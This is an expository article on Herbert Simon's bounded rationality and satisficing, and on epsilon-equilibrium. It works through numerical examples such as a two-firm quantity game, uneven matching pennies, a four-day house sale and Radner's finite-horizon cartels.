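# Bounded rationality in Simon's sense: agents that approximate optimal play, and the equilibria they reach

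## Exact optimal play and the ways of falling short of it

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each participant's result depends on the others' choices as well as their own, such as a chess game or two firms deciding how much to produce. Game theorists usually predict behaviour by assuming that every player works out an exact best strategy. The American economist and psychologist Herbert Simon (1916–2001) argued that real decision makers cannot do this, and that a theory of choice should describe how they decide with the capacities they have. He called the subject bounded rationality, meaning goal-directed choice by an agent with limited information and computing capacity.

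Economists, psychologists and computer scientists have since built many models of players who only approximate optimal play. The models differ in how they measure the gap between such a player and one who calculates perfectly, so this section describes the perfect player first.

### Players, payoffs and equilibrium

*Introduction to Noncooperative Game Theory* (Shoham and Leyton-Brown, 2009) defines a game by its players, the actions open to each, and each player's payoff for every combination of actions. A payoff is a number measuring how much the player values the outcome. It can stand for money but need not, since most people would rather have a sure million dollars than a coin toss for two million. A strategy is a player's rule for choosing an action, and it is called pure if it picks one action for certain and mixed if it picks among several at random with fixed probabilities.

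A best response is a strategy that gives a player the highest payoff available against the other players' strategies. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, each of which is a best response to the others, so nobody can gain by changing strategy alone. The mathematician John Nash proved around 1950 that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one such equilibrium if players may randomise.

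The last tool measures how far a player falls short. A player's loss is how much more that player could earn by switching to a best response while the others stay put:

loss = (highest payoff available against the others' strategies) − (payoff the player actually gets)

Many authors call this loss regret. Every player's loss is zero exactly when the players are in a Nash equilibrium. Computer scientists often add up the players' losses to measure the distance from equilibrium. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a broad overview of machine learning by trial and error, calls this sum NashConv.

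### Two firms choosing quantities

Suppose two firms sell the same product and each decides how much to make. The price is 120 minus the total they bring to market, and production costs nothing. If the firms make q1 and q2, the profit of the first is

q1 × (120 − q1 − q2).

Making more means selling more units, but it also lowers the price of every unit. For a fixed q2, the two effects balance at q1 = (120 − q2)/2, which is the first firm's best response. The second firm's best response has the same form. In equilibrium both firms play their best responses, so each makes q = (120 − q)/2, which gives q = 40. The price is then 40 and each firm earns 1,600.

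The firms could earn more as a cartel by producing the total that maximises joint profit, which is 60, or 30 each. The price would be 60 and each firm would earn 1,800. This is not an equilibrium, because the best response to 30 is 45, and a firm that made 45 while the other still made 30 would earn 2,025. A firm that keeps to the cartel therefore has a loss of 225 relative to its best response.

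If a firm's best response to its rival in this game is b, producing q earns it a profit of b² − (q − b)², so its loss is the square of its distance from the best response. Being one unit off reduces a profit of about 1,600 by 1, and being ten units off reduces it by 100.

### Uneven matching pennies

In ordinary matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. One wins if the coins match, and the other wins if they differ. The uneven version raises one of the prizes. Row chooses Top or Bottom, Column chooses Left or Right, and each cell lists Row's payoff and then Column's.

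| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 9, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Bottom** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

No pair of pure strategies is an equilibrium, so both players have to randomise. At Top-Left, Column would switch to Right. Row would then prefer Bottom, Column would answer with Left, and Row would go back to Top.

A player who randomises as a best response must be indifferent between the actions in the mix, since otherwise the player would drop the worse one. This condition determines the equilibrium probabilities. If Row plays Top with probability p, Column earns 1 − p from Left and p from Right, which are equal only if p = 1/2. If Column plays Left with probability r, Row earns 9r from Top and 1 − r from Bottom, which are equal only if r = 1/10. In equilibrium, Row earns 0.9 on average and Column earns 0.5.

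The prize of 9 belongs to Row, but it doesn't affect how Row plays. Row would also choose Top half the time if the prize were 1. Column reacts to the larger prize by nearly always avoiding Left. Each player's probabilities depend on the other player's payoffs, because they must keep the other player indifferent.

Players may randomize to avoid being predictable. Shoham and Leyton-Brown give the example of penalty kicks in football, where a kicker who always shot to the same side would soon find the goalkeeper waiting there. They also give an interpretation without randomization, in which each player takes a definite action and the probabilities describe the opponent's uncertainty about it.

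### Why exact play is often out of reach

Both games above can be solved in a few lines of algebra. Chess also has an exact solution, but it is much harder to find. Chess has no dice or hidden cards, so in principle one could work backwards from the end. One would first label every possible final position a win, a loss or a draw. One would then give each position one move earlier the best label that the player to move can reach, and repeat this step until the opening position had a label.

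Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, described this procedure and estimated the computation it requires. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side gives roughly a thousand possibilities, and a game of 40 such pairs of moves allows about 10^120 lines of play. A machine that checked one line every microsecond would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move. Shannon also imagined two players of unlimited intellect, who would look at the pieces for a moment before one resigned or they agreed to a draw.

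Many lines of play pass through the same position, so a dictionary with the right move for every position would be far shorter. It would still be enormous, since Shannon estimated that chess has about 10^43 positions. A more recent paper, *God numbers for Graphs, Games and Groups* (2026), gives an upper bound of 10^47, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) puts the Asian board game Go at about 10^171. Chess programmers have compiled the part of the dictionary that covers endings with few pieces left. According to ChessBase's *8 piece endgame tablebases first findings and interview*, the complete tables for seven pieces take up more than 18 terabytes in a compact format, and each extra piece has multiplied the size by over 100. Chess starts with 32 pieces. In the forum post *disk-based 8-piece TB generator*, the programmer known as syzygy, who had just written software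 that could in principle build the eight-piece tables on ordinary hardware, did not expect anyone to have the full set before the end of 2030.

Finding perfect play from the opening is somewhat easier than the number of positions suggests, because it does not require evaluating every position. Othello has roughly 10^28 positions and 10^58 possible games, but Takizawa (2023), in *Othello is Solved*, worked out the result of perfect play from the starting position and a strategy for each side that secures it. A game with such a solution is weakly solved. Checkers was weakly solved some years earlier, but chess has not been. A game is strongly solved when the value of every position that can arise is known. *Strongly Solving 2048 4x3* (2025) strongly solves a small version of the number puzzle 2048.

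Hidden information makes optimal play harder to find, and computing an exact equilibrium can be hard even when a computer can store every payoff. Chess shows the computational problem most clearly because nothing about the position is hidden from the players. As Simon and Schaeffer (1992) write in *The game of chess*, "Difficulty in chess is computational difficulty." A good player uses a limited amount of computing well, perhaps by studying a few lines deeply or many lines briefly.

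### Three meanings of "approximately optimal"

Approximate play can mean that the player loses little by not playing optimally, that the player's strategy is close to the optimal one, or that the player has solved a simplified problem exactly. Writers on the subject fairly often conflate these meanings, but a player can satisfy one and badly fail another.

Small loss has the practical advantage that anyone can check it without knowing the equilibrium, as Awasthi, Balcan and colleagues point out for pairs of strategies in *On Nash-Equilibria of Approximation-Stable Games*. To find a player's loss, one compares the player's payoff with the payoffs of the alternatives against the same opponent. Measuring how close the strategies are to an equilibrium requires an equilibrium to compare them with.

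The usual measure of distance between two mixed strategies is the share of probability that must be moved to turn one into the other. If the exact strategy plays Top half the time, a player who plays it 60% of the time is 0.1 away.

Strategies close to an equilibrium guarantee small losses. If payoffs run from 0 to 1 and both players are within a distance α of an equilibrium, neither player's loss exceeds 3α, as Awasthi and colleagues state. The opponent's deviation from equilibrium can raise the value of the player's best alternative by at most α and lower the value of the player's own equilibrium strategy by at most α. The player's own deviation lowers the player's payoff by at most another α.

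The guarantee does not run the other way. Take two partners who can each cooperate or cheat:

| | Cooperate | Cheat |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0.99, 3.01 |
| **Cheat** | 3.01, 0.99 | 1, 1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player always does better by cheating, although both would be better off if neither cheated. Here cheating gains a player only 0.01, since it brings 3.01 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0.99 against a cheater. That is enough to make mutual cheating the only Nash equilibrium. If both players cooperate, each has a loss of only 0.01, so by that measure cooperation is almost exactly optimal. But their strategies are as far from equilibrium as possible, because each player always cooperates and the equilibrium strategy never does. The payoffs are also far apart, at 3 each when both cooperate and 1 each in equilibrium.

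In the dilemma, the approximation helps the players, but it can also hurt them. Shoham and Leyton-Brown show how badly with a small game. Its only equilibrium gives both players 500. In another cell both receive 1, and neither can gain more than a tiny amount by moving alone. If the first player moved for that tiny gain, the second would then want to move too, and both would receive 500. Loss does not capture this because it measures what one player gains by switching while the others keep their strategies fixed.

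How much we can infer about strategies from a small loss therefore depends on the game. We can infer a lot in the case of the two firms, since both quantities must lie between 38 and 42 if neither firm's loss exceeds 1. The same is true of ordinary matching pennies, where Awasthi and colleagues show that moving away from the equilibrium always gives at least one player a substantial reason to switch. If every win is worth 1 and one player always shows heads, then at least one of the two players has a loss of 1/3 or more, whatever the other does.

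Allowing small losses restricts play much less in the uneven version. If Row always plays Top and Column plays Left one time in eleven, Row earns 9/11, where Bottom would have earned 10/11, and Column earns 10/11, where always playing Right would have earned 1. Each player loses only 1/11, even though Row has stopped randomising. Row's payoffs go up to 9, so a loss of that size is barely noticeable, and a theory that allows small losses barely restricts how often Row chooses Top.

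Chess programs have solved a simplified problem from the start. Because the full tree of moves is too large to search, Shannon proposed looking ahead a fixed number of moves and scoring the resulting positions with a rough formula that gives 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn, with small corrections for factors such as weak pawns and freedom of movement. The program then finds the best move under these scores, assuming the opponent tries to lower the score. This last step is exact, so all the error comes from the scores and the decision to stop looking ahead.

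How well the answer works in the real game depends on how accurate the simplification is. *Learning Equilibria of Simulation-Based Games* (2019) gives a guarantee for the case where every payoff in the simplified game is within a fixed small error of the true payoff. Every exact equilibrium of the simplified game then gives each player a loss of at most twice that error in the original game, because loss is a difference between two payoffs and each can be off by at most the error. No such bound is available for Shannon's scores, since a position scored as a pawn ahead may actually be lost.

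Uneven matching pennies shows the effect of a cruder simplification. Suppose both players ignore the size of the prizes and care only about who wins. They are then playing ordinary matching pennies, where the exact solution is for each player to choose each action half the time. In the real game, this is Row's equilibrium strategy, but Row has a loss of 2, because Row earns 2.5 and could earn 4.5 by always choosing Top. Column's loss is zero, even though Column plays Left half the time instead of the one tenth that the exact solution requires.

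## Simon's view: rationality lies in the procedure

The players who ignored the size of the prizes in uneven matching pennies had swapped a harder game for an easier one. Simon thought that people do something like this whenever a decision gets complicated. He wrote in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) that human attempts at rationality are at best "an extremely crude and simplified approximation" to what game theorists assume, and that people may not even use the best approximation within their reach.

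### Searching for something good enough

A perfectly rational chooser has to list every alternative, work out what each could lead to, and put a value on every outcome. When outcomes are uncertain, the chooser also needs their probabilities. Simon knew of no evidence that people do this, or could do it, in choices that are at all complex, so he proposed a model that requires less of them.

In Simon's model, people choose among the alternatives they actually consider, which may be a small part of those open to them. They judge each outcome as either satisfactory or unsatisfactory, and the line between the two is the aspiration level, a term Simon took from psychology. Someone selling a house might be satisfied with any price of $15,000 or more.

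Any seller would prefer $25,000 to $16,000, but Simon gave two reasons for treating them as equally good. Offers on a house often come one at a time, so the seller never has to choose between the two. And if extra money matters less and less above some point, treating all the prices above the line as equal may be a tolerable approximation.

The chooser starts from a set of satisfactory outcomes and looks for an action that can lead only to outcomes in that set. This takes information about a few promising actions and almost none about the rest. People usually examine alternatives one after another, so Simon assumed that they take the first one that passes. He later called this satisficing, a word that dates from a 1956 paper, according to a review of the research that followed (Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs, 2022, *Satisficing*). The phrase "bounded rationality" followed in 1957 (Giarlotta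 and Petralia, 2024, *Simon's bounded rationality*).

The same rule works for goals that have no common measure. A person comparing two jobs may care about salary, climate and how pleasant the work is, without being able to say how much salary a better climate is worth. They do not need to know this if they set a separate aspiration level for each and count a job as satisfactory when it meets every level.

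If the aspiration level were fixed, there might be no satisfactory alternative, or a great many. Simon therefore let it rise when people find satisfactory alternatives easily and fall when they struggle to find them, which tends to leave a few satisfactory alternatives. People can also respond to failure by considering more alternatives. In Simon's account, the more persistent they are, the more they do this instead of lowering their aspiration level.

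Simon tried the method on two positions from the middle of a chess game, looking at sequences of sixteen moves, eight by each player. He put the number of legal continuations at about 10^24, which agrees with Shannon's rate of about a thousand possibilities for each pair of moves. He looked only for a move that led to a clearly won position whatever the opponent replied, and had to examine fewer than 100 lines in each case.

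This evidence about how much searching the method saves comes from two positions that suited it. *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, Simon's 1953 draft for the RAND Corporation, describes them as combinations, which in chess are forcing sequences that win something decisive. A quiet position may offer no clear win to look for. Simon acknowledged that the saving depends on the game, because the positions a player can recognise as won must make up a good part of those that really are won. Even so, *From substantive to procedural rationality* (Simon, 1976) reports later studies in which expert players also searched little, seldom considering as many as 100 branches before moving.

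The 1953 draft also explains attack and defence, which Simon found hard to define in ordinary game theory. The attacker has a plan that seems to lead only to satisfactory positions, and the defender looks for a line of play that the attacker has misjudged. If both players were perfect, there would be no such line.

### Selling a house

The house sale has an exact solution, so we can measure how much the seller loses by satisficing. Suppose the seller has four days and receives one offer a day, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100. The seller must accept or reject each offer before seeing the next.

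To find the best policy, one works backwards. On day four the seller has to take whatever comes, which is 50 on average. On day three it makes sense to accept only an offer that beats the 50 that waiting is worth. Half of all offers do, and those average 75, so the seller can expect ½ × 75 + ½ × 50 = 62.5 at the start of day three. That figure is the threshold for day two. In general, if waiting is worth w, a seller with one more offer to come before that can expect

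50 + w²/200,

which gives a threshold of 69.5 for day one and an average price of 74.2 for the whole sale. The appendix to the 1955 paper has the general version of this rule. The right price to hold out for on any day is the price the seller can expect after refusing today and acting optimally from then on.

Suppose a seller holds out for 60 until the last day and then accepts any offer. On each of the first three days there is a 40% chance of an offer above 60, and such offers average 80.

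| | Optimal seller | Satisficing seller |
|---|---|---|
| **Day 1 threshold** | 69.5 | 60 |
| **Day 2 threshold** | 62.5 | 60 |
| **Day 3 threshold** | 50 | 60 |
| **Day 4 threshold** | 0 | 0 |
| **Average price** | 74.2 | 73.5 |

The satisficing seller gives up less than 1% of the price and needs to know far less. The optimal seller needs what Simon called "virtually complete information" about the chances of every offer on every remaining day, while the satisficing seller needs a deadline and a price to hold out for.

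But the seller has to find that price somehow, and 60 was a good choice. A seller who held out for 90 would average only 62.2, and one who held out for 30 would average 64.6. Simon expected real sellers to start with a high price, watch the offers, and adjust the price until an offer was acceptable, "without ever making probability calculations".

Adjusting matters most when the seller has misjudged the market. Suppose offers run only from 0 to 50. Both sellers in the table would then refuse everything until the last day and average 25, while the best possible policy would average 37.1. A seller who started at 60 and came down to 45 and then 30 before taking anything would average about 32.7. The same seller would have averaged 72.3 in the original market, so adjusting gives up fairly little there. An optimiser who allowed for both kinds of market could do better, but would need to know how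 likely each one was.

This agrees with the main conclusion of Artinger and colleagues, who find that satisficing usually does worse than optimising when the chooser knows all the possibilities and their probabilities, but can do better when nobody can list them. They also note that the optimal policy in search problems is often itself a threshold, so Simon's seller and the perfect one may both use a threshold and differ only in how they arrive at it.

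Some evidence suggests that people search in this way. In an experiment by Caplin, Dean and Martin (2011), which Artinger and colleagues describe, participants worked out the value of each option from a set of positive and negative numbers. They went through the options one by one, moved to better ones as they found them, and stopped once they had one above a certain level. Artinger and Gigerenzer (2016) found that virtually all the dealers they studied in the online used-car market set a high price, held it for a fixed time and then cut it, usually by a set margin, until the car sold.

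Giarlotta and Petralia report that critics have found satisficing hard to test because what counts as satisfactory depends heavily on the context. Another problem is that the choice can depend on the order of search. A chess player who could force checkmate in two ways will take whichever they notice first, and Simon admitted that he had no theory of which that would be. This problem doesn't arise in the house sale, because the buyers determine the order.

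### Judging the choice and judging the deliberation

In 1976 Simon named two standards for judging such sellers. Behaviour is substantively rational if it is appropriate to the person's goals under the conditions they face. One can therefore work out the right choice from the goals and conditions alone, without knowing how the person thinks. Behaviour is procedurally rational if it is "the outcome of appropriate deliberation".

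Simon uses the example of finding the cheapest diet that supplies enough protein, vitamins and minerals. With fixed prices and requirements, this problem has one substantively rational answer, and a traditional economist would be interested in that answer. Someone interested in procedural rationality would ask how to find it and how much work that takes.

Finding the best option sometimes takes too much work. A travelling salesman who wants the shortest tour of 20 cities has about 6 × 10^16 routes to choose from. A shortest one exists, but there is no point in recommending it to someone who can't find it. Simon concluded that a theory of rationality for such problems has to be a theory of efficient procedures for finding good solutions.

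The two standards can also conflict on easy problems. Experimenters showed people a random sequence of two symbols, one of which came up 70% of the time, and paid them for predicting the next one correctly. The best policy is to name the more common symbol every time, which is right 70% of the time. Instead, people looked for a pattern and named each symbol about as often as it appeared, which is right only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). The only exceptions Simon knew of were some expert game theorists at RAND. Looking for patterns is a sensible procedure in most of life, but this sequence had none.

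Simon's definition leaves open what makes deliberation appropriate. His lecture to American economists, Simon (1978), *Rationality as Process and as Product of Thought*, came closer by describing procedural rationality as the effectiveness of a person's procedures in light of human powers and limitations. But judging how effective a procedure is requires looking at its results. The comparison of the two house sellers relied on the average price, which only someone who knew the odds could calculate. Simon had accepted this in 1955, when he wrote that ranking two procedures usually requires a broader criterion that treats both as approximations. The exact benchmark therefore remains useful to a researcher studying the decision, even if the decision maker can't use it.

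### Two ways to satisfice

A decision maker who can't find the optimum can simplify the problem until they can solve it, or keep the problem realistic and accept a good-enough answer. Simon regarded both as satisficing. This use of the word is broader than the 1955 model suggests, since someone who simplifies may then optimise the simplified problem exactly.

His example of simplifying comes from his work with Charles Holt, Franco Modigliani and John Muth on factory scheduling. Orders rise and fall, and a factory can steady its production and workforce by holding stock. Today's stock affects tomorrow's decision, so the best plan for this month depends on the plans for all later months, and solving the general problem takes an enormous amount of computation. The four researchers assumed that every cost was quadratic, meaning it rises with the square of the distance from some ideal level. The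 best rule is then a simple linear formula, and managers need only a forecast of average sales, not an estimate of how uncertain that forecast is.

A single month shows why. If a factory makes x units, sales turn out to be S, and the cost is (x − S)², then the expected cost is

(x − average of S)² + variance of S.

The factory can't do anything about the variance, which measures how widely sales are spread, so the best x is simply the average.

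Simon and his colleagues thought that many real costs were close enough to quadratic, but he warned that one has to check this in each case before relying on it. Suppose, for example, that sales are equally likely to be 80 or 120, each unsold unit costs 1, and each unit the factory is short costs 9. The quadratic rule recommends making 100, with an expected cost of 100, while making 120 has an expected cost of 20.

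As an example of the other approach, which keeps the realistic detail, Simon cited the Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen, who planned national policy by setting targets for important quantities and looking for measures that would reach them. A chess player who looks for a clearly won position works similarly. In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978), Simon judged that neither approach was better in general.

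Muth later built on the factory model's quadratic case when he proposed that businesses' forecasts are, on average, what the correct economic theory would predict, an idea that became known as rational expectations. Simon remarked that what had been a satisficing simplification for some of the team had become, for Muth, a defence of perfect rationality. So a model with an exact optimum is not in itself evidence that anyone optimises.

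New procedures can also change behaviour while goals stay the same. Simon mentioned some agreement among economists that American firms held significantly smaller inventories once they had formal methods for calculating when and how much to reorder. A theory based only on the firms' goals and circumstances would not have explained why.

### Markets with few firms

Simon's boldest claim is that profit maximisation is ill-defined in an oligopoly, a market with only a few sellers, because each firm's most profitable output depends on its rivals' output, and theirs depends on its own. He called this "the permanent and ineradicable scandal of economic theory".

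In the nineteenth century, the French economist Antoine Augustin Cournot proposed a solution in which each firm treats its rival's output as fixed. In the two-firm example, each firm then produces 40 units. Simon argued that Cournot, like the economists who proposed other solutions, had made an assumption about the firms' procedure.

One such family of solutions shows how much depends on the assumption. Suppose each firm believes that for every extra unit it makes, its rival will make v extra units. The firm weighs extra sales against a lower price as before, but now expects each extra unit to lower the price by 1 + v instead of 1. If both firms reason this way, each makes

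q = 120/(3 + v).

| Belief about the rival | v | Output of each firm | Price | Profit of each firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It matches any increase | 1 | 30 | 60 | 1,800 |
| It doesn't react | 0 | 40 | 40 | 1,600 |
| It cuts back by the same amount | −1 | 60 | 0 | 0 |

Costs, customers and goals are the same in every row, but the firms' profits range from the cartel's profit to zero, depending on what they believe about each other.

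Simon's conclusion is too strong as a general claim, though. If both firms choose at the same time, neither can react, so only the middle row contains a correct belief. Nash equilibrium adds the requirement that beliefs be correct to Cournot's assumption, and this gives a definite answer.

The firms can reach that answer even without knowing each other's output. Neither firm would make more than 60, the best response to a rival that makes nothing. A firm that realises this about its rival will make at least 30, the best response to 60. If it also realises that the rival has reasoned the same way, it will make at most 45, and further steps narrow the range towards 40. But every step relies on an assumption about how the rival thinks.

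With three firms the argument fails. If the other two made 60 each, the third would do best to make nothing, and if they made nothing, it would do best to make 60. Every output from 0 to 60 is a best response to something the others might sensibly do. There is still only one equilibrium, at 30 each, but the firms can't reach it just by ruling out foolish outputs.

So game theory supplies a rule if the players reason in a certain way or have come to expect the right thing of each other. Other games have several equilibria, and even this condition isn't enough to select one. Simon found the theory "embarrassing in the wealth of alternative solutions it offers". In his Nobel lecture he added that if people agree on a criterion for a game and one of them later prefers a different criterion, the others have no logical grounds for proving that person wrong.

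Simon inferred that prediction has to start from the procedure people use to decide. When a situation is too complex to be transparent to them, he wrote, predicting what they will do requires knowing what information they have, how they represent the problem and what methods they can use to solve it.

How much one needs to know about the procedure depends on what one wants to predict. Simon himself cited the economist Gary Becker's finding that, under many decision rules, including irrational ones, people tend to buy less of a good when its price rises, because a higher price limits what they can afford. In the used-car market, according to Artinger and colleagues, an equilibrium model fitted the average price and the spread of prices well, but predicting how each price changed over time required the dealers' actual rule. The rule also explains why one dealer may ask different prices for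 two nearly identical cars, since the car that has been on the lot longer has already had a price cut.

### Why not just add the cost of computing?

Economists naturally reply to Simon that searching and thinking take time and effort, and that once the problem includes those costs, a person who stops at "good enough" is maximising after all. George Stigler made the best-known argument of this kind in 1961, using the example of a second-hand car buyer who keeps visiting dealers until the expected gain from another visit no longer covers its cost. Simon had shown the same formal equivalence five years earlier, for a person selling a house.

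Simon didn't think that counting the costs of calculation rescued perfect rationality, because people generally don't know these costs or the benefits. For the seller with four days, the value of refusing the first offer is 69.5, but finding that figure takes the whole backward calculation, with all the odds. A seller who must also weigh it against the cost of another day has a harder problem than before. Simon complained that theories of this kind "simply magnify and multiply" the difficulty. Besides doing the original calculation, the decision maker must now work out the costs and benefits of calculating more accurately, and the same question arises about that new calculation, without end.

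A defender of maximisation can answer that people need not calculate the best point to stop searching, as long as experience leads them to stop near it. Simon partly agreed, since he thought that aspiration levels that keep adapting might in the long run lead to the same choices as optimising with search costs. Artinger and colleagues report that people who can learn through experience come close to the optimal stopping rule.

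That defence works only if the problem stays the same for long enough, and Simon expected businesses to face too many disturbances for that. It suits a shopper who buys the same things every week better than someone selling a house for the first time.

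## Near-optimal payoffs: epsilon-equilibrium

Simon thought that predicting a choice in a complex situation requires knowing the procedure behind it. Roy Radner's *Collusive behavior in noncooperative epsilon-equilibria of oligopolies with long but finite lives* (1980) leaves the procedure out and assumes only that each player ends up close to the best payoff available, whether through careful calculation, a rule of thumb or long practice.

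A set of strategies is an epsilon-equilibrium if no player could gain more than a small amount, written ε, by switching strategy alone. For every player and every alternative strategy open to that player,

payoff from the current strategy ≥ payoff from the alternative − ε,

while the other players' strategies stay the same. In other words, nobody's loss exceeds ε. Setting ε to zero gives Nash equilibrium.

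Players might accept a small loss because looking for something better takes effort, changing a routine costs money, or they can't detect the difference. The model works the same way in each case. But the size of ε means little without the scale of the payoffs. In matching pennies, where the loser pays the winner 1, the loser can always gain 2 by switching. So, as Pradelski and Tarbush (2026) point out in *On the existence of pure epsilon-equilibria*, no pair of pure strategies is an ε-equilibrium if ε is below 2, and every pair is one if ε is 2 or more.

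### Small losses and larger shifts

Suppose both firms in the quantity game produce q. The best response to q is 60 − q/2, so each firm is 1.5 times as far from its best response as q is from 40. Its loss is the square of that distance:

loss = 2.25 × (q − 40)².

Let the tolerance be 16, which is 1% of the equilibrium profit of 1,600. If both firms produce the same amount, each one's output can then be up to 2⅔ units away from 40. If each makes about 37.3, the price is 45.3 instead of 40 and each earns about 1,692. If each makes about 42.7, the price is 34.7 and each earns about 1,479. A tolerance of 1% of profit therefore lets the price move by about 13% in either direction.

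The firms can also err in opposite directions. If one makes 48 and the other 32, the price stays at 40 and each has a loss of exactly 16, even though the first firm sells 50% more than the second.

With a tolerance a hundred times smaller, 0.16, the price can still range from about 39.5 to 40.5, so the range shrinks only tenfold. This happens because a firm's profit, plotted against its own output, is flat at its peak. A small deviation from the best output lowers profit very little, and the loss grows with the square of the deviation. A tolerance of ε therefore permits a deviation proportional to the square root of ε, which is much larger than ε when ε is small.

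A small cut in one firm's output changes the rival's profit much more than its own. If one firm cuts its output from 40 to 39, its own profit falls by 1, but the price rises by 1, so the rival earns 40 more on its 40 units. When both firms cut back a little, each therefore gains much more than it loses. Theories in which nearly rational firms cause swings in a whole economy rely on the same arithmetic.

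The square-root rule depends on payoffs that change smoothly with a player's choice. In the first section's prisoner's dilemma, players could only cooperate or cheat, and cheating gained just 0.01. A tolerance of 0.01 therefore let both players cooperate, but any smaller tolerance changed nothing.

### A cartel with a known end date

Small tolerances matter more when the same players meet repeatedly. Suppose the two firms choose quantities in each of T rounds, see each other's output after every round, and know T from the start. It seems they could sustain the cartel, in which each produces 30, by threatening to return to 40 if either firm cheats.

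Exact reasoning rules this out. In the last round there are no later rounds to consider, so both firms make 40. In the round before, both know that they will make 40 in the last round whatever happens now, so the threat doesn't deter them and they make 40 again. The same argument applies to every earlier round. Game theorists call this backward induction. Shannon's method for solving chess and the house seller's best policy work the same way.

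The result is a subgame-perfect equilibrium: the strategies form an equilibrium from every point in the game onwards, whatever has happened before. This rules out threats that nobody would want to carry out, such as flooding the market in the last round. Under this condition, the firms make 40 in every round, whether there are two rounds or a million. If the game had no last round, the argument could not start, and the cartel could survive. Benoît and Krishna (1996) call this sharp difference the finite horizon paradox in *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games*.

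Radner showed that the paradox disappears if firms settle for coming close to their best responses. Suppose each firm produces 30 units as long as both have always done so, and both produce 40 in every round after any cheating. A firm that cheats gains at most 225 in that round, then loses 200 in every later round because its profit drops from 1,800 to 1,600. The best time to cheat is therefore the last round, when no punishment can follow.

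Radner measured payoffs as averages over the industry's life, so this gain is worth 225/T per round. The cartel is an epsilon-equilibrium once

T ≥ 225/ε,

which is 15 rounds for a tolerance of 16. Milder cartels need fewer rounds:

| Output of each firm | Profit of each firm per round | Gain from cheating in the last round | Rounds needed if ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 1,728 | 36 | 3 |
| 34 | 1,768 | 81 | 6 |
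| 32 | 1,792 | 144 | 9 |
| 30 | 1,800 | 225 | 15 |

Sustaining the full cartel takes more rounds as the tolerance shrinks. A tolerance of 1 requires 225 rounds, and a tolerance of 0.1 requires 2,250. For any fixed number of rounds, the full cartel breaks up if the tolerance is small enough.

The firms can also end the cartel in any round. With 15 rounds and a tolerance of 16, each could produce 30 for the first seven rounds and 40 for the last eight. A firm that cheated in round seven would gain 225 once, just as before. Radner's theorem covers cartels of any given duration, provided the industry lasts long enough.

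### Many firms

Radner's second result concerns industries with many firms. To compare industries of different sizes fairly, Radner let the number of customers grow with the number of firms, so that the price depends only on average output, as Vienneau (2013) explains in *Perfect Competition Is The Same As Monopoly If You Do The Math Right*. In the example, the price becomes 120 minus twice the average output. Each cartel member still produces 30 units and earns 1,800, whatever the size of the cartel.

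Cheating is much more tempting in a large industry, because one firm can expand a great deal before the price falls much. With n firms, the gain from cheating once is

450 × (n − 1)²/n.

| Number of firms | Gain from cheating once | Rounds needed if ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 225 | 15 |
| 3 | 600 | 38 |
| 10 | 3,645 | 228 |
| 100 | 44,105 | 2,757 |

In a large industry, the cartel needs about 28 rounds per member. If the number of rounds grows at least that fast as firms join, the cartel can survive with any number of firms. Vienneau's title refers to this case.

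Radner found the opposite when the number of firms is large compared with the industry's life. Every epsilon-equilibrium is then close to perfect competition, in which firms treat the price as given and the price falls to the cost of production, here zero. Suppose 10,000 firms have 15 rounds to play and the price in the first is 10. One firm could gain about 125,000 in that round by expanding, while the tolerance is only 240 over the whole game. The other firms can punish that firm only by taking away its later profits, which for a typical firm total at most 25,200 over the remaining 14 rounds, so a price of 10 can't last.

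Vienneau notes that the textbook theory of perfect competition already relies on approximate optimisation, because its firms ignore the effect that each of them has on the price. Suppose there are n firms, each producing 60, and the price is zero. A firm that cut its output to 30 while the others stayed at 60 would raise the price and earn 1,800/n. With two firms, a firm that ignores this opportunity forgoes 900. With 113 firms it forgoes less than 16, so perfect competition is an epsilon-equilibrium for an epsilon of 16.

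### When to measure the temptation

The cartel lasts to the final round only if firms average the gain from cheating over the whole game. In that round, cheating can raise a firm's profit of 1,800 by 225, or 12.5%, whether the game has lasted 15 rounds or 15,000. A firm in that round has no obvious reason to spread the gain over past rounds.

Mailath, Postlewaite and Samuelson (2003), in *Contemporaneous Perfect Epsilon-Equilibria*, therefore propose a stricter test. At every point in the game, each player's loss in payoffs from then on, valued at that point, must be at most ε. They call this a contemporaneous equilibrium and Radner's version ex ante, because Radner's values the loss as of the start of the game.

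They illustrate the difference with a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Two players who cooperate get 2 each, and two who cheat get nothing. If only one cheats, the cheat gets 3 and the cooperator loses 1. Suppose a payoff one round away is worth 95% of the same payoff now. Cheating in the last round gains 1 in that round, but the longer the game, the less that gain is worth when measured from the start. With a tolerance of 0.1, a game of 46 rounds is long enough for the players to cooperate throughout under Radner's test. Under the contemporaneous test, any tolerance below 1 makes both players cheat in the last round, and backward induction then makes them cheat in every round.

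Benoît and Krishna add that a small average loss can add up to a large total. A loss of 16 a round comes to 16,000 over 1,000 rounds. One could apply the tolerance to the total instead, but the full cartel would then need a tolerance of 225, which is trivial compared with the profits of a long game but large compared with those of the last round. That tolerance would also permit the cartel in a single-round game, so repetition would not explain the cartel.

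Mailath and colleagues mention a compromise that Radner considered, which averages the gain over only the current and remaining rounds. With a tolerance of 16, the two firms can then keep the cartel going while at least 15 rounds remain, counting the current one, and produce 40 each in the last 14. This is closer to what people do than exact theory is. Benoît and Krishna judge that models with a known end and near-optimising players agree better with observed play than models with no end, which don't account for how people typically behave in the closing rounds.

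The contemporaneous test rules out less cooperation in the quantity game than in the prisoner's dilemma, because the firms can choose outputs between 30 and 40. For example, the tolerance could be 16, applied to a firm's total rather than average payoff from each round to the end.

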